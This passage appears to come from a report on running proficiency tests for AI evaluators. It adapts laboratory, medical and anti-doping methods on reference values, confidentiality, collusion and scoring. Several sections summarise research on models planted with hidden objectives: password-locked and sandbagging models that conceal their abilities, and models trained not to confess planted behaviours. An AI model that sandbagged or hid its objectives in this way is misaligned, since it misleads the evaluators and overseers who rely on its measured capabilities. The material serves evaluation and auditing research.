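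Suppose a locked model solves 30% of tasks without the password and 70% with it. An evaluator who gets the model to 62% has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden points, or 80%. The 70% has some run-to-run noise, which the coordinator can reduce with more runs. It also depends on the coordinator's scaffold, because unlocking the model doesn't make up for poor tools. An evaluator with better tools could score above 70% without making an error, so the reference value holds only for a stated set of tools and a stated budget.

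The coordinator must also decide whether participants may fine-tune the model (train it further). Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. If fine-tuning were allowed, most participants might reach the ceiling, and their results would hardly differ.

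#### Searching for a planted objective

In a 2025 auditing game, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and had four teams search for it without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The model had learned to please the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting features inside the model, which takes more access than an ordinary API provides.

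The basic requirements of a proficiency test are several teams, one model and a known answer. But "found" or "not found" is a coarse result, and a team's failure is evidence about its skill only if every team had the same access and time. The coordinator also needs a new model for each round, because people cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by UK AISI and its partners. One group prepared five models, of which three were honest and two were sandbaggers that concealed their true abilities. Some models also had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A second group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and were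 confident that the only model fit for deployment was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

The labels in this game are also uncertain. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest model could score up to 5 points below the original model the group had made it from. Taylor and colleagues set this limit because there is no reliable way to tell whether a model has lost an ability or is hiding it.

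#### Larger sets of models

Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models in 2026, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model on either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

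The researchers did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an investigator could find a real problem that nobody had planted and get no credit for it. Chemists have the same difficulty when they add lead to water that already contains some. Matched controls help with this. The 2026 paper *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, for example, pairs each of five models with a control that lacks the planted behaviour. If an evaluator reports the same problem in both, that problem is probably not the planted behaviour.

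### Are planted properties easier or harder to find than natural ones?

A substance that a chemist adds to a solid such as soil may be more loosely bound than the same substance would be in nature. Thompson and colleagues warn that laboratories may then recover an unrealistically large share of it. A planted behaviour could be too easy to find for a similar reason.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training a model on a narrow topic left traces in its internal activity from which researchers could identify the topic. Mixing unrelated material into the training data weakened the traces.

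Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models given the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internals still did much better on some of these models than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder to find in "student" models that had learned them from another model's answers. The usual way of planting behaviours therefore probably makes these tools look better than they are.

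Planting a property can also make it harder to find, because the process can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule. The models' chat quality averaged 86% of the original model's, so the researchers retrained them with a gentler method. They tried nine tools, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its results improved most on the models that regained the most general ability.

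Models trained to sandbag could also be easier or harder test cases than models that sandbag without such training. Taylor and colleagues think that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. But the sandbaggers in their study never reasoned about whether to underperform, so evaluators could not detect them by reading their written reasoning.

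The coordinator therefore cannot use a fixed factor to correct for planting. Comparing participants on one planted model is fair in that they all face the same difficulty, but the ranking may not hold on other models. In AuditBench, tools that helped the agent on the easier models often hurt it on the harder ones. An evaluator that relied on such tools could come first on one set of models and last on another. It seems best to plant each property in several ways and publish the results for each method separately.

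A coordinator can also check results against a property that a model has naturally. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. For 90 questions, the researchers compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers and a different model confirmed it.

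This reference is less certain than a password because GPT-4.1-mini may know things that the censored model never learned. A fact missing from an evaluator's results may therefore be one the model doesn't know, rather than one the evaluator failed to find. But if the same evaluators do well on both the censored models and the planted ones, the planted ones are probably a reasonable substitute.

### Measurement by a reference team or a group of experts

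A single reference team works well for a fixed protocol because the true value is the score a faultless run would give, and others can check the team's code and transcripts against the written instructions. With 200 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error from run-to-run noise is at most 0.8 points. According to Thompson and colleagues, the main drawback is that the work can cost more than it is worth.

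If evaluators choose their own methods, this standard error leaves out the reference team's offset. In the Network's pilot, for example, the US institute's stated uncertainty of 0.3 points on SQuAD 2.0 did not include the effect of its prompts, which was much larger. A developer usually has the most experience with its own model, but making it the reference team would let it set the standard for judging itself.

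Expert teams can catch each other's gross errors, but Thompson and colleagues caution that getting them to agree precisely enough to be useful takes about as much effort as certifying a material. Experts who use only their routine methods will on average do no better than most participants.

A reference value based on only a few expert teams is also imprecise. If expert teams' offsets have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of three teams has a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding teams reduces this error, but in a field of a few dozen organisations, each team that helps set the reference value leaves one fewer independent participant.

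### Consensus of the participants

Most laboratory schemes derive the reference value from the consensus of the participants' own results. This costs nothing extra, and participants tend to accept it because none of them has a higher status than the others. Thompson and colleagues report that in chemistry the consensus is usually very close to reliable independent values.

The pilot's results on GSM8K, the school maths test, show what can go wrong with few participants. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% when it corrected its set-up, while the UK stayed at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%.

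| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three results | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Singapore's deviation from the median | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| UK's deviation from the median | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| US's deviation from the median | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Average of the three results | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| UK's deviation from the average | +1.1 | −1.0 |

The UK's result did not change, but the correction moved its deviation from the median from 0 to −1.4, more than twice its stated uncertainty of 0.6. Using the average doesn't help, because the correction then moves the UK from above the reference value to below it. The UK's deviation of 0 before the correction also meant very little, because the median of three results is always one participant's own result.

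Thompson and colleagues have a rule for deciding when a reference value is too uncertain. The coordinator divides the square of the value's standard error by the square of the standard deviation that the scheme tolerates in participants' results. If the ratio is above 0.1, any scores should carry a warning such as "provisional". If it is above a second limit, which the coordinator sets between 0.1 and 0.5, the coordinator should not issue scores.

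If the participants' results vary by exactly the tolerated amount, the ratio for their average is one divided by the number of participants. The ratio is 0.2 with five participants and 0.125 with eight, so scores would be provisional at best in either case. Reaching 0.1 takes ten participants, and Thompson and colleagues consider a consensus of fewer than about 15 undesirably uncertain.

#### Why consensus misleads for the most a model can do

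A consensus works if participants' results are as likely to be too high as too low. When evaluators try to find the most a model can do, nearly all errors make the result too low, because any weakness in the set-up lowers it.

In the invented example below, the model can solve 70% of the tasks within the agreed budget.

| Evaluator | Result (%) | Deviation from the true value | Deviation from the median |
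|---|---|---|---|
| P | 68 | −2 | +10 |
| Q | 62 | −8 | +4 |
| R | 58 | −12 | 0 |
| S | 56 | −14 | −2 |
| T | 51 | −19 | −7 |

P is the best evaluator but deviates most from the median, while R appears perfect despite missing 12 points. Adding participants would not solve this. If a hundred evaluators fell short by 11 points on average, their average would be about 59%, and its small standard error would make the wrong value look precise.

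Methods for handling outliers can make this problem worse. Thompson and colleagues suggest excluding extreme results, for example those more than 50% away from the median. If four evaluators got a model to solve 20%, 22%, 24% and 25% of very hard tasks and a fifth reached 45%, the coordinator would exclude the fifth result, which may be the only one that matters for safety.

Something similar would have happened in the pilot, where the US team put extra effort into its prompts for SQuAD 2.0. Its deviation from the median would have been +5.2, the largest of the three. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a biased majority can make an accurate participant look bad. They also warn that a bias shared by the participants as a whole may go unnoticed for a while, though they say this is rare except in small groups that use the same method. AI evaluators are a small group, and many of them use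 similar software. If they were scored against a consensus, they would also have a reason to stop improving their elicitation once they expected to match the others.

### The highest verified result

For the most a model can do, a better reference value is the highest result that the coordinator can verify. This takes four steps:

1. Participants submit their results with transcripts and frozen code.
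2. The coordinator reads the transcripts behind the highest result and rejects successes that came from cheating, leaked answers or faulty scoring.
3. It runs the same code again on the shared model with the same budget, and scores the new attempts with its own program.
4. The score from this replay becomes the reference value.

Without the replay, luck would inflate the reference value. Suppose eight evaluators are equally good and would all average 60%, but each result has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the eight results will be about 62.8% on average. A replay has new random error, so it averages 60% again. The coordinator has to use the replayed score even if it is lower than the original, because taking the higher of the two would inflate the reference value again. Replaying several methods and choosing the best score also inflates it, though by less, and more attempts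 per replay would reduce this effect.

Scoring errors are harder to remove, because a replay with the same faulty scorer repeats them. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half when people reviewed the runs scored as successes, so the coordinator needs human reviewers as well as its own scoring program. If participants tuned their code on the test tasks, the replay should use new tasks, and the coordinator should run the other participants' code on those tasks too.

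Counting a task as solved if any participant solved it would compare each participant's result with what the model can do in everyone's attempts combined. With eight participants making five attempts each, a result from five attempts would be compared with a score from 40. A task that the model solves in only 5% of attempts would then have an 87% chance of counting as solved.

Even a verified maximum is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has found might bring it out. The coordinator should therefore publish the reference value as "at least 68%" and describe each deviation as the shortfall from the best known method. Adding a password-locked model to the round would give some idea of how much even the best participant tends to miss.

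### When to publish no reference value

Thompson and colleagues advise coordinators to give up on a consensus if the results fall into two or more separate groups and nobody can tell from the methods which group is right. Participants then get a summary of the data but no scores. An AI coordinator should do the same if it cannot replay the highest result, or if it has no independent value and too few participants for a consensus.

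Results sometimes fall into separate groups for a simple reason. For example, half the evaluators might count a model's exploits as successes and the other half as failures. If the coordinator announced in advance which rule applies, it can take the reference value from the group that followed that rule. Where two quantities are both useful, as with the two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, each can have its own reference value. Thompson and colleagues permit this only where there is a clear need, and participants must know beforehand which procedure defines the value.

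Without a reference value, the coordinator can still publish the differences between pairs of participants. The true value cancels out of each difference, as long as both participants measured the same thing on the same model. In the pilot, Singapore's correction changed the difference between Singapore and the UK on GSM8K from −4.9 to +1.4 points, but the US result stayed 1.6 points above the UK's. If the published uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.6 for the US and UK are standard errors, the standard error of the US–UK difference is about 0.8, so the difference is only weak evidence that the two institutes measured differently.

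Pairwise differences show how far evaluators disagree but not who is right. They also cannot reveal an error that all participants share. The report should state both limits, because readers may otherwise assume that the evaluator with the middle result is correct.

### Yes/no verdicts

The coordinator can check an evaluator's verdict on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by comparing the reference value with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the reference value is 60%, with a standard error of 2 points. An evaluator who concludes that the model is below the threshold is almost certainly wrong. If the reference value is 51% with the same standard error, the coordinator cannot mark either verdict as wrong and should report only how many evaluators gave each. If the reference value is a lower bound, the coordinator can use it to prove that a model has crossed the threshold,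 but not that the model has stayed below it.

Planted properties give a definite right answer, but the coordinator needs many models to distinguish skill from luck. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least two of five models right 81% of the time, but would get 15 or more of 20 right only about 2% of the time. Some of the models must have no planted property, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by flagging everything. If participants must describe what they found, the coordinator also has to set the number of guesses, since the ten that Sheshadri and colleagues allowed make success much easier than one would.

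Asking for a probability gives more information than asking for a yes or no. In the sandbagging game, the investigators had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough. Their final probability for Yew, an honest model, was 95%. Yew was a small model with extra layers that only made it look larger, so its ordinary performance could pass for underperformance.

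The coordinator can measure how far each probability deviates from the truth, counting a sandbagger as 100% and an honest model as 0%. Averaging the squared deviations penalises confident mistakes most. Across the five models, this average was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have given. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their probabilities. The 90% requirement gave them a reason to do so, so a round robin should score the probabilities and set no such threshold.

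## Who learns whose result: confidentiality, blinding and collusion

The organisers have to decide before the round who will learn how far each evaluator's result deviates from the reference value. A round robin involves other secrets too, and it helps to treat each separately because they protect different people.

| Secret | Whom it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Which participant produced which result | The participant | Clients, rivals, the developer, the press |
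| Which model is under test | The developer, and the test if participants could look up scores | Readers, sometimes participants |
| The test questions | The test | Participants before the round, developers who could train on them |
| Hazardous or proprietary details in transcripts | The public, the developer, participants with their own methods | Attackers and competitors |

Organisers can keep some identities secret and publish others. In the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Seah and colleagues named the nine participating members and about 70 contributors, but identified the models only as Model A to Model F. Readers learn that Model A has closed weights and is larger than Model B, but not which company made it. The main aim was to learn about method, and keeping the models anonymous probably helped to focus attention on that.

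When a round robin is meant to judge evaluators, the organisers should normally name the model. Outsiders could then repeat the measurement, and a government could consider whether an evaluator's error on this model is likely to recur on others. The developer has a stronger claim to secrecy if the results expose a weakness it has not yet fixed.

Hiding the model's identity from participants would stop them from looking up its published scores, but it is hard to do. Models often give their own name when asked, and an evaluator could compare the model's answers with those of likely candidates, using the same statistical tests a coordinator uses to check the shared model. It is simpler to choose tasks on which the model has no published score.

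A developer that serves the model through its own API can see every test question the participants send. It may promise not to keep them, but the coordinator cannot easily check this. Unless the exercise runs on a neutral site, the organisers should assume that no question can be reused in a later round. If the developer also takes part, nobody on its evaluation team should have access to the server's logs, which contain the other participants' work.

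### Code numbers and published names

Commercial proficiency tests normally give each laboratory a code number and list the results by code, so a laboratory can compare its result with the others without knowing whose they are. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the international standard for organisers, also makes the list of participants confidential. Only people involved in running the scheme may know who is taking part, unless a participant or customer waives confidentiality. The accreditation body PJLA has the same rule in its checklist for the published standard. Organisers may still use the data in academic articles if nobody can identify a participant, "including by inference".

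Regulators can obtain results through an exception in the standard. An organiser may release confidential information if the law requires it or a contract authorises it, and must then tell the client what it released, unless the law forbids that. Buchta, Marrington and colleagues explain in *Behind the scenes of EQA* that in medical testing, national law determines whether supervisory authorities also receive the assessment of a laboratory.

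The contract for an AI round robin could include a similar exception, so that a government that relies on an evaluator can ask for that evaluator's result. But governments also take part through their own institutes, so the office that receives the results should either be separate from the institute or receive them only after the round ends.

When national measurement institutes compare their standards, such as those for mass or voltage, the report names each institute next to its result. The names are needed because the comparisons support official statements that one country's measurements are equivalent to another's. ISO/IEC does not usually call these comparisons proficiency tests, because the institutes have to establish their competence beforehand.

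AI evaluators resemble both measurement institutes and commercial laboratories. Government AI institutes are few and public, and other governments may want to rely on their work, which is a reason to publish results with participants' names. Private evaluators, like commercial laboratories, could lose clients if a poor result were published. Neither kind of evaluator has an established way to prove its competence in advance, so naming participants would be riskier for them than it is for measurement institutes.

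### Why codes protect little with eight participants

Suppose eight evaluators take part and their names are public, as in the Network's exercises, but the report lists their results under codes instead of names. To help readers understand the results, the report also gives three facts about each participant.

| Code | Type of organisation | Had access before the model's release | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
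| 1 | Developer | Yes | Own |
| 2 | Developer | No | Own |
| 3 | Independent | Yes | Own |
| 4 | Independent | Yes | Public |
| 5 | Independent | No | Public |
| 6 | Government | Yes | Public |
| 7 | Government | No | Public |
| 8 | Government | No | Public |

Outsiders can often find these facts elsewhere. Developers tend to name the organisations that tested a model early, and evaluators describe their tools in their own publications.

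The type of organisation alone identifies nobody for certain, though an outsider who guessed within each type would match three of the eight correctly on average. Early access then identifies codes 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the scaffold separates code 3 from code 4. That leaves the outsider unsure only about codes 7 and 8. The two institutes behind those codes know their own scores, so each can identify the other.

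In a scheme with 200 laboratories, the same three facts might leave dozens of laboratories in each group. Here they allow twelve combinations, more than the number of participants. The organisers could leave out the three columns, but readers would find it much harder to see why the results differ. Readers could still identify a participant that has published its own score for the same test elsewhere.

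If a scheme has too few participants for a meaningful statistical analysis, the standard requires the organiser to work out another way to assess them and tell them what it is. The standard sets no minimum number of participants for anonymity, but its condition about inference suggests that an organiser with eight participants usually needs their consent to publish a detailed analysis. Medical schemes offer a precedent. Buchta and colleagues note that laboratories can waive their anonymity to contribute to regional or national comparisons of rarely measured quantities.

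Participants should give or refuse this consent before they test. If they could decide after seeing their results, those who had done well would identify themselves, and readers would suspect the others of doing badly. Once six of the eight had identified themselves, an outsider would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly which of the last two was which.

### Whether to publish names

Names seem better than codes for a proficiency test of AI evaluators. A government learns little from a report that one of eight evaluators measures 15 points too low unless it knows whether that is the evaluator it relies on. Codes are also unfair if readers can break them. In the example above, readers could identify six participants, and if one of the other two had done badly, both would be under suspicion.

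Fear of reputational harm may keep some evaluators from joining if results are published under their names. Developers could also misuse the names. A developer that wanted a low estimate of its model's hacking skill could hire the evaluator with the largest shortfall, but readers could allow for the shortfall if it were public. If results were published under codes instead, a developer that had worked with several evaluators might know which of them tends to report low figures, while the public would not.

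A good evaluator may also perform unusually badly in a single round. The organisers could run a trial round that identifies participants by code and omits the three columns, then publish names from the next round on. All participants would have to agree to this at the start.

Publishing names may also require the developer's cooperation, because non-disclosure agreements can prevent evaluators from discussing their work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, proposes terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Companies would allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees. They would also narrow non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies could request only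 temporary redactions, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. The letter also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions.

Developers who accepted these terms could not veto a named comparison on their models. But the letter binds no company, and its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations, signed in a personal capacity. It also does not address when the organisations may share findings. It calls for several of them to be embedded in each company, where they may meet often and talk to the same staff. If they discuss their findings before each has recorded its own, some of the differences they are supposed to report may disappear.

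### Collusion and copying

Participants who learn each other's results can make a round robin useless without lying. The five evaluators in the first section reported 52, 58, 60, 61 and 69, and their between-evaluator spread was about 6 points. If the lowest and the highest heard the other results, rechecked their work and arrived at 58 and 61, the five results would be 58, 58, 60, 61 and 61, and the estimated spread would fall to about 1.2 points. A reader would conclude that the evaluators agree five times as closely as they do.

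ISO/IEC requires every organiser to plan how to prevent collusion and falsified results, and what to do if it suspects either, but does not specify the measures. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that test athletes' samples. Its *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021), in force until the end of 2026, forbids laboratories to contact each other about a sample they know is part of an assessment until all of them have reported their results. WADA regards any such contact as an attempt to get round the assessment, and may suspend or revoke the accreditation of the laboratories involved.

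Other parts of the standard discourage copying. WADA may send different samples to different laboratories, so a copied answer could be wrong. It also gives penalty points for late reports and counts a result more than 15 days late as a false negative, which limits what a laboratory can gain by waiting to hear from others.

Some laboratories have sent their test samples to another laboratory for analysis. In the United States, a medical laboratory that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against Wade Pediatrics, a medical practice whose laboratory had sent out its test samples.

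An AI evaluator could do something similar by having another participant run the model, or by asking the developer what score it got. But evaluators normally use each other's open-source tools and get advice from developers on elicitation, so a complete ban on outside help would conflict with the rule that participants use their everyday methods. Anti-doping laboratories face the same conflict. They sometimes seek a second opinion on a real sample, but WADA forbids this for samples they know are tests.

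A reasonable compromise for AI would be to let participants use any tool or advice they had before the test tasks were released. From the release until the last submission, they could not discuss the tasks, their settings or their results with each other or with the developer. They would send questions about the shared model to the coordinator, who would send each answer to everyone.

The coordinator can also look for signs of copying. It could mix a few tasks unique to each participant into the common set, so that a copied list of results would not match the copier's tasks. Copied transcripts are easy to recognise because two independent runs of a long agent task at an ordinary temperature almost never produce the same text. An evaluator that adopts a more generous scoring rule after a phone call with another participant is much harder to detect. If participants have deposited their code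 and plan beforehand, the coordinator can at least see that the rule has changed.

### Sealed results first, shared logs afterwards

Participants can debug their code together, as in the Network's pilot, and still produce independent results if the exercise keeps the two stages apart:

1. Before the deadline, each participant puts its results, its logs and a long random string into one file. It sends the coordinator only the file's hash.
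2. After the deadline, everyone sends in the file itself, and the coordinator checks it against the hash. A participant that fails to send its file has failed the round.
3. The coordinator asks all participants to check for simple slips, such as swapped columns, without telling anyone how far off its result is or in which direction.
4. The coordinator closes the first set of results. Only then does it disclose the reference value and share the logs.
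5. Participants look for the causes of their deviations together. Anyone who finds a fault can submit a corrected figure with an explanation.
6. The report gives both figures.

The hash commits a participant to its result without revealing it, so nobody at the coordinator can leak the score before the deadline and the participant cannot change it afterwards. The hash has to cover the logs and the random string as well as the score. If it covered only the score, anyone could find the score by hashing all 1,001 possible values from 0.0% to 100.0% and checking which one matched.

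The first figure should determine the participant's deviation, and the corrected one helps to show whether a slip or a weakness in the method caused it. In its pilot, the Network published both figures for the result Singapore corrected, and ISO/IEC requires organisers to keep the original and amended data and to record who made each change and when. The coordinator should leave corrected figures out of the between-evaluator spread and any consensus value, since they are no longer independent. It should also reject any first result that arrives after step 4, as medical schemes do once they have published the target value.

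Sharing logs ends any anonymity among the participants, because readers can tell from the scaffold and prompts whose logs they are. Rivals could also learn from each other's methods, and the log of a successful hacking run may amount to instructions for an attack. The coordinator could restrict the logs to people who have signed an agreement, and keep the dangerous ones on a server where participants can read but not download them. Before publishing logs, it could use the kind of temporary redaction that the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, although some attack details may still be dangerous when the redaction period ends.

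The people who run the exercise can leak information too. ISO/IEC extends the duty of confidentiality to committee members and contractors. If participants sit on the committee, as in the arrangement Thompson and colleagues describe, the committee should see only coded results until the first set is closed.

### Should evaluators know they are being tested?

In all the designs so far, participants know they are taking a test, so they may take more care than usual. ISO/IEC tells organisers to instruct participants to treat test items like routine samples, and WADA forbids laboratories from tuning their instruments specially for a test. Both rules are hard to enforce when a laboratory knows which samples are tests.

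WADA therefore uses two kinds of test sample. Laboratories know that a *blind* sample is a test but not what it contains, while a *double-blind* sample is not identified to them as a test. Every laboratory receives at least 15 blind and 5 double-blind samples a year. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) explains that anti-doping organisations deliver the double-blind samples, which look just like those from athletes. Where possible, the double-blind samples come from people who took a banned substance under controlled conditions, so they contain the same breakdown products as a sample from an athlete who had taken it.

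Double-blind samples will remain part of WADA's system after the rules change on 1 January 2027. Under its *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), a laboratory that receives them for a major sporting event must analyse them satisfactorily to be allowed to test at that event.

Comparing an AI evaluator's results on announced and blind tests could help explain its errors. Suppose an evaluator falls 4 points short of the reference value when it knows about the test and 10 points short when it does not. If the models and tasks are similar and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the extra 6 points probably come from a lack of time or care in its routine work.

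Disguising a model is much harder than disguising a urine sample. An evaluator would probably recognise a public model under a false name. A specially trained model, such as a password-locked one, would be harder to recognise, but a developer would have to present it as a real product awaiting release. That would give the developer a role in running the test, and evaluators might trust its later requests less. An anti-doping laboratory can fit five extra samples into its routine, while a false assignment could take up days or weeks of an AI evaluator's scarce staff time. The field is also so small that news of a false assignment would soon spread. WADA forbids laboratories that recognise a double-blind sample from telling others, but the organisers of an AI exercise could hardly enforce such a rule.

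Hiding the comparison would be more practical than hiding the model. A developer that is about to release a model could commission the same assessment from two or three evaluators as an ordinary job. None of them would know that the others had the same assignment or that a coordinator would later compare the results. Evaluators would agree in advance that one of their jobs each year might be compared in this way, but they would not know which. Under a related arrangement, WADA can remove the identifying details from real samples and have the samples analysed again, including by another laboratory.

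A hidden comparison has weaknesses too. The developer knows about it and could give one evaluator more help than another, so the coordinator should see all the developer's correspondence with the evaluators afterwards. There may also be no reference value, in which case the evaluators' results can only be compared with each other.

Scoring is the easiest part to test without the evaluator knowing. If an evaluator regularly marks transcripts for a client, the client could include 20 for which several experts have already agreed on the correct verdicts. This would take little of the evaluator's time. The result would show whether its everyday marking is too generous or too strict, but not how well it runs a model.

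## How to calculate and publish each evaluator's deviation

Once the first results are closed, the coordinator calculates how far each one is from the reference value. Laboratory schemes have standard formulas for this. (Earlier formulas used the letters D and E for other quantities. From here on they have the meanings in the table.)

| Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|
| D = x − X | How many points too high or too low the result is |
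| u(D) = √(u(x)² + u(X)²) | How uncertain that deviation is |
| E = D / (2u(D)) | Whether the deviation is larger than the stated uncertainties can explain |
| z = D / s | Whether the deviation is too large for the purpose of the measurement |

Here x is the participant's result and X is the reference value. Their standard uncertainties are u(x) and u(X), which for a test score are usually standard errors. The spread s is the standard deviation that the organisers judged acceptable before the round.

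If E is above 1 or below −1, the two values disagree by more than their uncertainties allow. A faultless participant will get such a score by chance about 5% of the time, so with eight faultless participants there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will. For z, Eurachem gives the usual limits: an absolute value of up to 2 is satisfactory, between 2 and 3 is a warning, and 3 or more is unsatisfactory.

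The two scores can disagree. In this invented example, X is 60% with a standard uncertainty of 1 point, and s is 4 points.

| Evaluator | Result (%) | u(x) | D | E | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 56 | 0.5 | −4 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| H | 48 | 8 | −12 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| J | 48 | 1 | −12 | −4.2 | −3.0 |

G has a real error that is small enough to tolerate. H stated its uncertainty honestly, but its result is too far off to be useful. J is just as far off and much too confident. If the coordinator published only E, H would look better than G, and any evaluator could get a good score by claiming a large uncertainty. If the coordinator published only z, nobody could tell H from J.

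ISO lists five ways to set s: expert judgement, experience from earlier rounds, a general model, data from a previous study of the method's precision, and the results of the current round. The last is risky for AI because, if the evaluators disagree widely, s will be large and almost everyone will pass. A first exercise has no earlier rounds, so experts would have to decide how large an error is acceptable in a release decision.

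The reference value also has to be precise enough. If its uncertainty, u(X), is more than 0.3 times s, Eurachem recommends a variant of the z-score called z′, which includes u(X) in the denominator. Thompson and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the ratio of u(X)² to s², which is nearly the same because 0.3 squared is 0.09.

### The pilot's maths scores

The formulas also work for comparing two participants, as in the Network's pilot, if one participant's result takes the place of X.

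GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This gives 0.61 percentage points for the UK's 94.8% and 0.51 for the US's 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published ± figures of 0.6 and 0.5 for these scores without explaining what they mean, but they are probably standard errors because they match these values. It published no uncertainty for Singapore, where the same formula gives 0.83 points for the first result and 0.53 for the corrected one.

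| Comparison | D | u(D) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| US minus UK | +1.6 | 0.80 | +1.0 |
| Singapore's first result minus US | −6.5 | 0.98 | −3.3 |
| Singapore's corrected result minus US | −0.2 | 0.74 | −0.1 |

Singapore's first result was clearly inconsistent with the US result, and the correction removed the inconsistency. The difference between the US and UK results is right at the limit for consistency.

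### Comparing results question by question

This calculation treats the institutes as if each had drawn its own 1,319 questions at random. In fact, they all used the same ones. An unusually hard set of questions would have lowered all three scores, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. The result is equivalent to

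u(D) = √(u<sub>A</sub>² + u<sub>B</sub>² − 2r u<sub>A</sub>u<sub>B</sub>)

where u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Miller developed the method for comparing two models, but it suits two evaluators of one model even better, because the same model will tend to fail on the same questions.

For the pilot, r is unknown because the Network published only total scores, but these totals limit its possible values. The US run got about 48 questions wrong and the UK run about 69, a difference of 21. The uncertainty depends on how many of these errors the two runs shared.

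| Wrong in both runs | Wrong only in the UK run | Wrong only in the US run | u(D) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 48 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 45 | 24 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 0.34 | 2.3 |

If b and c are the numbers in the second and third columns, u(D) is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The two runs very probably shared some of their errors, so the evidence that the US and UK measured differently is stronger than it looks from the totals. For Singapore's first result, E is between −3.2 and −4.8 no matter how much the errors overlap, so the conclusion stays the same.

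The difference between the US and UK results could be well outside chance even though their 95% intervals overlap. Readers often compare results by checking whether the error bars overlap, and they could miss such a difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends publishing an interval for the difference itself. To calculate it, the coordinator needs participants to submit their score on every question. The same applies when it compares a participant with a reference team that ran the same tasks.

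#### Repeated attempts

Comparing results question by question does not remove run-to-run noise, but repeated attempts reduce it. Miller gives an example with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' underlying success rates. The smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 points with ten.

When two evaluators test the same model, their question-by-question scores should correlate much more strongly than the scores of two different models. If the correlation is 0.9, Miller's formula gives 11.8 points with one attempt and 4.5 points with ten. Extra attempts therefore help more when comparing evaluators than when comparing models.

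Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour, and Miller shows that it can increase the variation between questions. In his example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

#### Standard errors that are too small

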